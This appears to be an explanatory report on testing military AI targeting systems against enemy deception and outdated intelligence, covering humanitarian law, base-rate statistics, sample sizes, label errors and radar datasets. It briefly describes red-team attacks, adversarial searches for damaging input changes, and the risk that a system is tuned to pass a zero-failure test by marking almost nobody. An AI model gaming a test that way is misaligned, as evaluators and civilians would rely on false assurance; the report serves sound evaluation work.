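# Testing military AI against deception and poor intelligence

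## What is tested, and what a test would have to show

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in sensor images, to flag people and places as possible targets, and to advise commanders. Before they rely on such a system, and while they use it, they gather data on how it behaves under stated conditions and judge the data against stated criteria. This is called test and evaluation (T&E). For example, software might use satellite images and intercepted phone traffic to mark a building on the edge of a town as a command post. An officer must then decide whether to believe the mark, knowing that the enemy keeps a headquarters if she ignores a correct one and that a weapon may hit a family at home if she acts on a wrong one.

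A test is useful to a military AI's user only to the extent that its conditions resemble the ones she faces. The enemy may have disguised a command post as a clinic, or an empty house as a command post, and the file on the building may be four years old. A high score on clear pictures of tanks is little evidence that the system can handle such deception or outdated intelligence.

### The systems

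A target recogniser is a model that detects and classifies objects or people in sensor data. It takes a video frame or a radar return and outputs a box around an object, with a label such as "truck" and usually a confidence score. The output does not show who owns the truck or why its driver is there.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a person to approve. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the US military. Lyngaas's 2026 CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, describes how such software takes in data from satellites, signals intelligence and other sources, and presents possible targets in a workflow for military leaders to consider. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that staff used to do the same job across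 eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

Armed forces have also begun to put large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into these platforms. Some run as AI agents, which are programs that take several steps on their own, such as querying a database, processing the result and querying again. According to Lyngaas's sources, Anthropic's model Claude sifted data in the 2026 war with Iran and flagged potential targets for commanders. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) relays reports that Maven also contains xAI's Grok, and that Grok generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets that US forces engaged within 96 hours. Such a model gives the officer fluent prose, and the two lawyers warn that this obscures the computation behind it. A tester therefore has to trace an answer back to the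 records it came from, which takes more work than checking a box drawn on an image.

Other systems are weapons that select their own targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that a supervising operator can override. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. It also discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from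 finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

Whatever its legal merits, testers have a practical reason to like that idea. Each system uses the output of others, so every one can pass its own test and the combination can still fail. For example, a recogniser labels a building, an agent retrieves that label from a database, and the decision-support system ranks the building. The officer may then see a database entry with no sign that it came from a blurred image.

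### The legal standard

*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts, sets out most explicitly what an attacker must establish. Article 48, the rule of distinction, requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

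When doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one. Article 52 sets a narrower rule for objects. If an object is normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, an attacker in doubt must presume that it is not contributing to military action. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This plainly covers a recogniser inside a missile. Whether it covers software that only recommends depends largely on how widely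 one reads "means or method".

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Those states are still bound by customary law, the rules that arise from consistent state practice and bind every state whether or not it has ratified a treaty. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) summarises a long inquiry into that practice by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The inquiry found that distinction and the duties to do everything feasible to verify targets and to call off mistaken attacks are customary, both in wars between states and in civil wars. The questions it left open include how to classify a person in case of doubt.

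The United States has changed its position on the presumption of civilian status. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries from the military academy at West Point, reports that the Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contains such a presumption. The Lieber Institute quotes the July 2023 revision, which requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise. The Pentagon's General Counsel, Caroline Krass, announced the change in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). She added that the law does not stop commanders from making timely decisions based on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

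One military lawyer objected, also in the Lieber Institute series, that doubt almost always exists in targeting and that he could not tell a commander what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. T&E needs a stated criterion, and nobody can work out from Article 50 whether a system's marks must be right 90 percent of the time or 95 percent. An armed force has to choose the figure itself and answer for it. The former Pentagon lawyer Gary Corn told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. Test results bear directly on that question, and a commander who relied on a system in conditions where nobody had ever tried it would have difficulty justifying the decision.

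### Why the line is hard to see

When two uniformed armies fight in open country, appearance largely shows who is a combatant. Article 44 of the Protocol obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing one. A fighter who cannot do so because of the situation keeps his combatant status if he carries his arms openly during the engagement and while visibly deploying for it. Many recent wars are fought in very different conditions. A report to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent (2019) describes urban battlefields where civilians and combatants intermingle and military objectives stand close to civilian objects.

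The definitions also get harder to apply. The ICRC's *Civilian person* defines a civilian in a war between states as anyone outside the armed forces who takes no part in a mass rising against an invader, and in a civil war as anyone who belongs neither to the state's forces nor to an organised armed group. Membership of an armed group often has no visible sign. The ICRC has proposed the term "continuous combat function" for members whose standing role is to fight, but according to a text in the ICRC casebook, they are very difficult to identify in practice. Under Article 51, civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". When the ICRC issued guidance on the meaning of direct participation, it called the question one of the most difficult unresolved issues in this body of law.

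So status can depend on conduct and purpose, which no sensor records. A camera can show a man digging beside a road at night, but analysts have to infer whether he is laying a bomb or mending a water pipe. They often do this from his pattern of life, a record of a person's or place's routine movements and contacts. Buildings are hard to classify for the same reason, since "use" is one of the tests in Article 52 and use changes. A school with a radio room in its basement may become a military objective and cease to be one when the radio is removed. The people around it remain civilians throughout, because under Article 50 a population keeps its civilian character even when fighters are present.

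This makes scoring difficult, because testers score a system against ground truth, meaning what was really there, as established independently of the system. On a test range, they know the ground truth because they placed the tanks themselves. In a war, someone has to find out afterwards, if anyone can, what a building was at the time of the strike. When the target is a person, the ground truth may itself include a legal judgement, on which two competent lawyers could differ given the same facts.

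### Deception and degraded intelligence

Deception means deliberately misleading an enemy's people or machines, using decoys, camouflage, disguise, false signals or planted data. Degraded intelligence means information that is old, missing, noisy, contradictory or wrong, whether or not an enemy caused the problem. For example, a clerk may mistype a coordinate, or cloud may hide a town for a week. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 listed human error, communications degradation and coding errors as causes of failure alongside enemy cyber attacks. Woodcock and Dorsey attribute the US strike on a school at Minab, Iran, in February 2026 to outdated records.

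Deception and degradation overlap, because an enemy can also cause degradation, for example by jamming a sensor, but they need different tests. A tester can reproduce degradation by deleting a month of a good intelligence file and letting the rest age by a year, then count the extra errors. That count should hold for other files that have decayed in a similar way. An opponent's deception need not resemble last year's sample, because he looks for whatever fools the system and then does more of it. Deception is a distribution shift that an opponent designs, where "distribution shift" is testers' term for any difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets in use.

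The law permits much of this deception. Article 37 of the Protocol allows ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys (an inflatable tank, for example), mock operations and misinformation. It forbids perfidy, which means inviting an adversary to believe that the law protects you, with intent to betray that belief, in order to kill, injure or capture him, for example by feigning surrender or civilian status.

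A test programme that covered only lawful ruses would leave out the disguise most dangerous to civilians, which is civilian dress. A sensor records the same pixels whether a disguise is lawful or not, and a system tuned to catch fighters dressed as farmers will tend to mark more real farmers too. Before 2023 the Pentagon's manual, as quoted by the Lieber Institute, argued against the presumption of civilian status on the ground that fighters might exploit it in this way. But under Article 51, an enemy's violation does not release the attacker from its obligations towards civilians, including the precautions of Article 57.

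### Stages of testing and kinds of error

Verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validation shows that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A recogniser can fully meet a specification written for desert imagery and still be useless in a city.

Armed forces traditionally test systems in two stages, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes for the US Air Force. Developmental testing runs alongside engineering and checks components, software integration and technical performance against the contract. Operational testing has typical users try the whole system in conditions as close as possible to real use, and measures whether they can accomplish a mission with it. A system is fielded if it passes operational testing and returns to the developmental stage if it fails.

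AI disrupts this order. The National Academies consider it certain that models in use will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Developers then retrain the model, so the old test result is for a version that has been replaced. Evaluators must test the new version under both the old conditions and the newly observed ones. Some systems skipped the sequence altogether. For example, the Air Force added Project Maven, an earlier AI effort, to a major programme that was already in the field.

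Operational testing also has to include the officer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should raise doubt, appears only when a person is in the loop, and it probably depends on workload. Michael Kurilla, a retired general, told an audience in 2026 that US Central Command had built a system able to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Many people share the work, so this figure doesn't measure how long anyone spends on a decision, but a trial that gives each officer a quiet half-hour per target would not reproduce the conditions they work under.

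Whatever the stage, the result for each object falls into one of four cells. The numbers here are invented, for a test on 200 buildings of which 50 are military:

| Ground truth | System marks it as military | System does not mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Correct mark: 40 | Miss: 10 |
| Civilian | False positive: 20 | Correctly left unmarked: 130 |

A false positive is a civilian person or object that the system marks as military, and a miss is a military one that it fails to mark. The system was right about 170 of 200 buildings, an accuracy of 85 percent. It missed 20 percent of the military buildings and marked 13 percent of the civilian ones. But the officer is asking about a building the system has already marked, so she needs to know its precision, the share of its military labels that are correct. In the test, 40 out of 60 were correct, or 67 percent, so one mark in three was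 wrong. Precision would be lower in her town if military buildings were rarer there than in the test, because it depends on the base rate (the share of fighters or military objects among everything the system examines).

Camouflage and disguise cause a system to miss military targets, while planted data can cause false positives in which it labels civilian buildings as military. Decoys fit poorly into the confusion matrix because labelling an inflatable tank in an empty field as military is an error that lowers precision but puts no civilian in danger.

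Statistics come first among the kinds of evidence because they determine how much a test of a given size can prove. They are followed by tests on recorded data, patterns drawn from intelligence, simulation, attacks by a red team (a group that plays the enemy and tries to make a system fail), and trials with operators and equipment. The record of use in Ukraine and investigations of strikes that killed civilians add evidence from war. Auditors and commanders weigh such evidence when they decide whether to field a system, sometimes in the form of an assurance case, which combines a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two.

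## What statistics allow a test to prove

Suppose a system examines the records of all 100,000 adults in a district, 1,000 of whom are fighters. In testing, it found 95 percent of fighters and wrongly marked 1 percent of civilians as fighters. If it does equally well in the district, it will mark 950 fighters and 990 of the 99,000 civilians. Its precision is 950 out of 1,940, or 49 percent, so a marked person chosen at random is slightly more likely to be a civilian than a fighter.

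Accuracy does not show that about half of the people the system marks in the district are civilians. The system is right about 98,960 of the 100,000 people, or 99 percent, but software that marked nobody would be right about 99,000. A balanced test set also hides the problem. Testers have good reason to use equal numbers of fighters and civilians, since a random sample of the district would contain hardly any fighters. But on 1,000 of each, the same system would mark 950 fighters and 10 civilians, a precision of 99 percent.

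The general relation is Bayes' rule, which Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, applies to mass surveillance. In the terms of the example:

odds that a marked person is a fighter = (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate) × odds before the mark

The odds before the mark are 1 to 99. The detection rate is 95 times the false-positive rate, so the odds after the mark are 95 to 99, slightly worse than even. To reach a precision of 90 percent in this district, the system could mark only about 106 civilians, so its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

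Intuition is a poor guide to how often rare coincidences occur. Pollanen imagines a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, each with a 0.5 percent chance of fitting an innocent person, and flags anyone who fits at least 15. The chance that an innocent person fits 15 indicators chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. The chance that an innocent person fits at least 15 of the 1,000 is about 0.0226 percent, or about 226 innocent people in a city of a million.

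Specialists get this wrong as well. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, complains in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people still have no clear idea what counts as a "low" false-alarm rate, 22 years after a well-known warning about base rates in computer intrusion detection. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) faults the European Union's highest court for leaving the problem out of its ruling on the screening of passenger records. To avoid the error, *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) recommends counting people instead of multiplying percentages. If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people, then testing 1,000 people will flag about 50 healthy people along with the one who is sick.

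Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. The legal article *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses "rate of false positives" for the share of marked people who are not targets, so the rate is one in 100 when 99 percent of them are targets. Calculated that way, the invented system's rate is 51 percent, although it marks only 1 percent of civilians. Anyone who reads such a figure in a test report should check what the tester divided by.

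Suppose 500 of 1,000 fighters disguise themselves, and the system finds only 30 percent of those, or 150. It still finds 475 of the other 500, so it marks 625 fighters in all. Suppose also that the records later go out of date and the false-positive rate triples.

| Situation (invented) | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| Half the fighters in disguise | 625 | 990 | 39% |
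| Disguise and poor data | 625 | 2,970 | 17% |

The disguise raised the misses from 50 to 375 but added no civilians to the list, while the poor data added 1,980. Reporting only the precision would hide this difference, which matters because a commander who learns that fighters are being missed may loosen the threshold. In Wolf's own example of that tradeoff, only half of the targets show every feature on a list. A rule that demands all the features may be right 99 times in 100 and still miss half of the targets. A rule that accepts 90 percent of the features finds more targets but also marks more civilians.

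### How many cases a claim needs

To claim that a system's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester needs to run it on about 3,000 civilians without an error. If the system wrongly marks a share p of civilians, the chance that it makes no error on n independent ones is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after n civilians without an error, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular adverse event in their own patients.

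A test therefore needs about 3,000 civilians and no errors to support a claim that the error rate is under 0.1 percent. With one error it needs about 4,700 civilians, and with two about 6,300. Even then, an error rate of 0.1 percent would affect 99 civilians in the invented district.

A system with a true error rate of 0.1 percent still has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 civilians without an error, so if a contractor submits 20 such versions, on average one passes by luck. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) also raises the possibility that developers have tuned a system to pass. The easiest way is to make it mark almost nobody, so a test on civilians needs a companion test on fighters. In guidance for the Pentagon's evaluators, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) prefers a completely new test set for each test event, because data that a developer has seen can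 no longer test how the system handles unseen data.

The bound applies only to the mix of people in the test. The system may confuse farmers working at night with men laying bombs. If 60 of the 3,000 civilians were such farmers, a test with no errors bounds the error rate for them at 3/60, or 5 percent.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and this assumption fails easily. A drone camera that films one truck for 100 seconds at 30 frames a second gives the tester 3,000 views of one case, because the angle, the light and the make of truck hardly change between frames. Houses in one street also have similar roofs and may share a single entry in somebody's file. If a test covers 3,000 houses in 60 streets, and the system is always right or wrong about a whole street at once, the tester has only 60 independent cases and the bound is again 5 percent. In most real streets the results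 would be partly correlated, and the tester has to estimate how strongly.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) used two public datasets of laser scans recorded from cars. When they counted each continuous recording as one unit, neither dataset had enough units to show that their detector met any of the error limits. Pattern-of-life data also contain fewer independent observations than the number of days recorded. Pollanen estimates, using what he calls a heuristic, that 365 daily observations are worth only about six independent ones if the correlation between days lasts for about 30 days.

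Failures also cluster because of the system itself and its surroundings. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several ways this can happen: inputs can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there, one failure can corrupt the software's internal state, and conditions can become steadily more stressful. In some of the paper's scenarios, a test with no failures supports less confidence than a test with a few, because isolated failures are evidence that failures do not cluster. An unbroken run of successes could also result from the system spending the whole test in easy conditions.

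### Average error and worst-case error

Even 3,000 independent civilians would leave the problem of deception untouched. Let e(x) be 1 if the system errs on case x and 0 if it does not, and let D(x) be the share of x among the cases that the testers assume. A test estimates an average over this fixed distribution:

average error = Σ D(x) · e(x)

An enemy who practises deception changes the shares and can create cases that D does not contain. Let S(B) be the set of all distributions that he can bring about at a cost of at most B. The cost includes money, risk and whatever fighting power he gives up, for example by leaving heavy weapons behind so that his men can pass as farmers. The error under deception is then

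worst-case error = max over all Q in S(B) of Σ Q(x) · e(x)

The average error does not bound the worst-case error. A case with D(x) = 0 adds nothing to the average, however badly the system handles it. If the system misses every fighter who travels by hay cart and the test data contain no hay carts, the average error can be zero. The worst-case error, counted over fighters, is still 100 percent, because an enemy with enough hay carts can move all its fighters that way.

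Adding a few such cases to the test barely helps. In the invented district, the system misses 5 percent of ordinary fighters and 70 percent of disguised ones. If testers had disguised one fighter in every 100, the measured miss rate would have risen from 5 percent to 5.7 percent, a change few people would have noticed. When half the fighters wear the disguise, the miss rate is 37.5 percent. According to Lincoln Laboratory, a larger sample reduces random fluctuation and a more diverse one reduces bias, so more data from the same distribution would only make the estimate of the average steadier. The laboratory also advises evaluators to report performance on subsets, which here would have shown the 70 percent miss rate for disguised fighters.

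If the enemy's means are limited, a test can again bound the system's error. Suppose the enemy can disguise at most 100 of their 1,000 fighters because they have only so many civilian vehicles. In the worst case, the system misses all 100, plus the 50 it would have missed anyway, for a total of 150, or 15 percent. The tested average is useful here because the limit on disguises also limits how far the worst case can exceed it. Similarly, if the enemy can make no kind of case more than twice as common as it was in the test, the error can at most double.

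Physical limits also help, because if the enemy can alter an object only slightly, say by covering a tenth of its surface, testers can search the permitted changes for the most damaging one. Lincoln Laboratory recommends using an optimisation procedure to look for the worst change to each input, and reporting the result next to the average under random changes. It describes the result as a lower bound on the model's robustness, which is true only if the search finds the worst change. If it doesn't, a more patient enemy may find a more damaging one. The same limitation applies to all attack experiments.

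Each of these limits is a claim about the enemy, usually drawn from intelligence. If the estimate of his vehicles is wrong, so is the 15 percent. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses, suggests a measure that depends less on a fixed list of threats. Testers would estimate how quickly an adversary can find a way to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can counter it. If the enemy needs two weeks to find a new disguise and the developers need six to retrain and retest, he has a working disguise for six weeks out of every eight. The study also calls for testers to have access to the system's decision process, because without it they have no basis for inferring how the system would behave in situations they did not try.

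### Wrong reference labels

The discussion so far has assumed that testers know who the fighters are. In war, they score the system against labels that people wrote, and some of those labels are wrong.

Errors in a test's labels can make an accurate system look worse than it is. In an example with 1,000 cases, each either "fighter" or "civilian", the system is right about 950. The test's labels are wrong in 10 percent of cases, independently of the system's errors. The label is therefore right in 855 of the 950 cases that the system got right. It is wrong in five of the 50 that the system got wrong, and in those five the system and the label agree because they make the same mistake. Measured agreement is 860 out of 1,000, or 86 percent, although true accuracy is 95 percent. Even a perfect system would score only 90 percent. A tester who knows the label error rate can recover the true accuracy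 by subtracting 10 points from 86 and dividing by 0.8, which gives 95.

The effect is much worse when fighters are rare. With the same 10 percent error rate in the labels, 900 real fighters and 9,900 civilians in the invented district are labeled as fighters. The system marked only 954 of these 10,800 people, so it appears to find 9 percent of fighters when it really finds 95 percent. Even if only 1 percent of the labels were wrong, it would appear to find 48 percent.

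Adding labellers does not always reduce missed cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people miss a larger share of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rarer. Pooling more judgements reduced misses in every condition except one with 10 percent positive cases, where individual labellers already missed more than half of them. A majority vote cannot fix this, because if each of three labellers independently misses 60 percent of the fighters, the majority misses 65 percent.

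Errors in the test labels that are independent of the system's own errors make a good system look worse than it is, which draws complaints. Shared errors make a system look better than it is. Suppose the system takes a person's status from an old membership list, and the testers take their labels from the same list. If the list is wrong about 100 people in 1,000, the system is wrong about the same 100. The system's answers then match the labels 100 percent of the time, but only 90 percent of them are correct.

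No amount of data from that source will reveal the problem. After 3,000 cases with no disagreement, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below 0.1 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. The rule is sound, but the tester has applied it to disagreements with the list instead of errors about people. To find the errors, someone has to establish the status of a random sample of people from evidence that does not depend on the list. A small sample is enough to expose an error rate this high, since about six people in a sample of 60 would turn out to have the wrong status.

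### Reports that share an origin

Analysts can make the same mistake when one report seems to confirm another. Suppose one type of report names half of the fighters in the invented district and 5 percent of the civilians. That makes 500 fighters and 4,950 civilians, so 9 percent of the people named are fighters. If a second, independent report of equal quality is added, 250 fighters and about 248 civilians appear in both, so the share of fighters among them is 50 percent. Among people named in three such reports, the share is 91 percent.

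If the second and third reports only repeat the first, all three name the same 5,450 people, and the share of fighters stays at 9 percent. Each person's file still contains three reports, just as it would if the reports were independent.

Such copies arise even when no enemy is involved. For example, an informant tells the same story to two agencies. One analyst enters it in a database, another cites the entry in an assessment, and a language model later retrieves both documents and summarises them as two sources. A deceiver who understands this process needs to plant only one story where others will copy it.

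To check for this weakness, testers can plant one false report in a copy of the database, let it spread through the usual summaries, and measure whether the system's confidence rises with each repetition. It should not. The check requires a record of where each item came from. If the software discards that record, neither the tester nor the officer can tell how many separate sources the reports came from.

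The officer's own review can also repeat the same evidence. Wolf distinguishes two ways a human operator might review a proposed target. The operator can look over the data the system used and ask whether the result seems right, or check the target for a feature the system has not used. If the data are false, the first kind of review will tend to repeat the system's error. The second adds evidence, provided the new feature does not come from the same source.

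### Comparison with human performance

A defender of the invented system can reply that 49 percent precision means little until someone measures the precision of the analysts it would replace. People also misread blurred images and trust old files. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason AI must produce more false positives than a human-only method. The US military made a similar comparison in Project Maven, which had no formal requirements for model performance, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). Users accepted a model mainly when they and the Maven team agreed that it had performed adequately in operational conditions compared with existing non-AI systems.

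The reply is a good one, since an army that rejects a flawed system will go on using flawed analysts. But agreement among users is weaker evidence than a measured comparison. For the comparison to be fair, the system and the analysts must judge the same cases with the information available at the time. If analysts examine only people about whom they already have a tip, and 300 in every 1,000 of those are fighters, their precision will be 98 percent with the same error rates that give the system 49 percent. The analysts must also have their usual workload, and the people who label the cases must be independent of both sides, because analysts scored against their own labels will always get 100 percent.

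The comparison also needs enough cases on which the two disagree, because cases that both get right or both get wrong do not show which is better. Suppose that, out of 3,000 civilians, analysts wrongly mark 30 and the system wrongly marks 20, including 10 people whom both get wrong. The system makes a third fewer errors, but the evidence that it is better comes only from the 20 people whom only the analysts got wrong and the 10 whom only the system got wrong. If the two were equally likely to err, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

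Deception further complicates the comparison between the system and human analysts, because a disguise that fools a camera model may not fool a person, and vice versa. A test that uses only tricks developed against human observers will make the system look too good by comparison. In a fair test, the team playing the enemy has time to develop tricks against both. It may also be most useful to compare analysts alone with analysts using the system, since the officer will have both.

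Finally, a system with the same error rate as human analysts can do more harm because it examines more people. If analysts have time to examine 2,000 people from the invented district and wrongly mark 1 percent of the civilians among them, they mark about 20 civilians. At the same rate, the system examines everyone in the district and wrongly marks 990.

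## Tests on recorded data

Most published scores for target recognisers come from tests on previously recorded sensor data. Suppose an army has 10,000 drone images of vehicles from one province. Analysts label the vehicle in each image as a tank, a truck or a bus, and testers set 2,000 of the images aside. Developers train the recogniser on the other 8,000. During training, a program repeatedly compares the recogniser's label for each image with the analyst's and adjusts the recogniser's internal numbers to reduce the error. The testers then run the recogniser on the 2,000 images kept out of training and count how many it labels correctly.

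The test images have to be new because a recogniser can memorise the ones it was trained on. MIT Lincoln Laboratory explains that a more complex model almost always makes fewer errors on its training images, but beyond some point it makes more errors on unseen ones. Developers therefore hold back part of their training data, typically 10 to 20 percent, and choose the version of the model that does best on that part. The final score needs images that were used neither to train the model nor to choose the version. To keep this test set secret, an evaluator can send developers the images without labels and score their answers, or get the model and run it herself. The laboratory also suggests that developers predict their score beforehand, since a large gap between prediction and result may mean that the model has memorised its training data.

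These precautions detect a recogniser that has memorised its 8,000 training images, but not one that works only in the province where the drone flew, because all 10,000 images come from there.

### Ways of dividing the data

If the drone circled one parked tank and took 50 pictures of it, a random split would put about 40 of them in the training set and 10 in the test set. The recogniser would then be tested on a tank it was trained on, in the same field and light. This would make the score too high, and counting one case many times would also make it uncertain.

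The remedy is to hold back whole groups of images for the test set. Holding back every image from one town shows whether the recogniser works in a new place. Holding back every image from one camera does the same for a new sensor. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, measured how much the choice matters. They recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle from the air with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. They then trained ten networks, dividing the images between training and testing in several ways. Random guessing would identify the right type 2.5 percent of the time.

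| What is new in the test images | Training images | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% | 60.9% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 24,361 | 84.6% | 49.0% |
| Steepness of the view | 24,361 | 43.1% | 21.8% |
| Scene | 19,584 | 33.6% | 12.9% |
| Side of the vehicle in view | 18,636 | 29.0% | 14.9% |

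The random split had far more training images than the others, which must have raised its score somewhat. But the best networks reached 85 to 89 percent on a new polarisation or band when trained on 24,000 to 28,000 images, so a shortage of images cannot explain most of the fall to 34 percent in new scenes.

The way the data is divided also changes which network scores best, so an army that chose by the random split could buy one that does worse on unfamiliar ground. SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 other radar images, had the highest score on the random split, 96.4 percent, but scored only 19.5 percent in new scenes. HDANet, which learns to outline the vehicle as well as name it, scored 89.1 percent on the random split and had the highest score in new scenes, 33.6 percent.

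Liu and colleagues hired their vehicles and sites, so they could not split their data by opponent, and they did not split it by date. Armies need both kinds of split. If developers train a recogniser on images up to March and testers score it separately on April, May and June, the three scores show how fast it goes out of date as the foliage changes or the enemy starts welding cages onto tanks. A split by opponent, with one army's vehicles and habits in training and another's in the test, matters to a force whose archive comes from its last war. Real archives rarely allow a clean split of either kind, because the opponent, season and terrain tend to change together, so a tester who sees the score drop cannot tell which change caused it.

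### Recognising the field instead of the tank

In MSTAR, the standard test collection for radar recognisers, the ground around a vehicle can help a network identify it, a flaw that specialists have known about for two decades. American military laboratories recorded the collection in the 1990s, and it contains images of ten types of military vehicle. Researchers usually train networks on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test them on images taken at 15 degrees. The networks now get about 99 percent right. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the middle of every training and test image, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network still identified the type of vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

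A network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it only if the ground looked slightly different for each vehicle type, and differed in the same way in the training and test images. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) found one such difference in MSTAR. The brightness of the vehicle relative to its surroundings varied by type, and did so in the same way in both sets. When they evened out this ratio, the networks relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still used its texture.

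The same researchers measured how much of each network's evidence came from the ground. They blanked out the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground in every combination and recorded how much each region added to the network's score for the right answer. Across eight networks, the ground supplied between 27 and 50 percent of the total. This reliance could not be seen from test accuracy alone. The network with the highest accuracy, 98.2 percent, relied most on the ground and took only 27 percent of its evidence from the vehicle.

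The vehicle is nearly enough by itself, since a network that Shaya trained and tested on the vehicle alone scored 98.5 percent. But a network trained on both the vehicle and the ground comes to depend on both, so the ground can still do harm. Shaya recounts an earlier experiment in which removing the ground from the test images cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent. Some of that fall may come from the black border, which was not in the classifier's training images.

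Testing a network in new scenes gives more natural evidence. Shaya trained a network on Liu and colleagues' images of two simple scenes. It scored 96.8 percent on further images from those scenes and 22.8 percent on images from a factory, a town and a wood. The same trained network produced both scores, so the amount of training data cannot explain the difference. A network that saw only the background scored 75.6 percent in the old scenes and 6.9 percent in the new ones. When Shaya showed the first network only the vehicle, its accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent, so the background had been causing some of its errors.

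Still, removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points. The new scenes are also harder than the old ones, because walls and trees hide parts of the vehicles or add echoes that mix with the vehicles'. The test therefore cannot measure how well the network would do in a new scene as open as the old ones, where it might do much better.

Developers have tried several ways to make networks rely less on the background. One is extra training on radar images, since most networks are first trained on ordinary photographs. In Shaya's tests, SARATR-X, which had this extra training, relied on the background 4 to 6 percentage points more than a network without it and did no better in new scenes. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) proposes penalizing a network during training for using the background. Its tests were on MSTAR, where the background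 is the same kind of grassland throughout, so they are weak evidence about any other place. HDANet's outlining helped in new scenes, but it still got two out of three vehicles wrong.

Shaya proposes that testers who report a network's accuracy also report its accuracy with the vehicle removed and with only the vehicle visible. This requires two extra training runs and would have exposed the problem in every case above. It does not repair the network, but a buyer who saw 99 percent next to 73 percent would at least know to ask for a test somewhere else.

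### Vehicles missing from the library

Armies usually have thousands of images of an enemy's old tanks but only a handful of its newest one, often from a single angle. Shaya simulated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types from two angles and 10 types from only one, then testing it on images from the angle missing for those 10. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly identified the 10 types only 9 percent of the time. A network trained without images of any of the 40 types from the test angle did better, at 22 percent.

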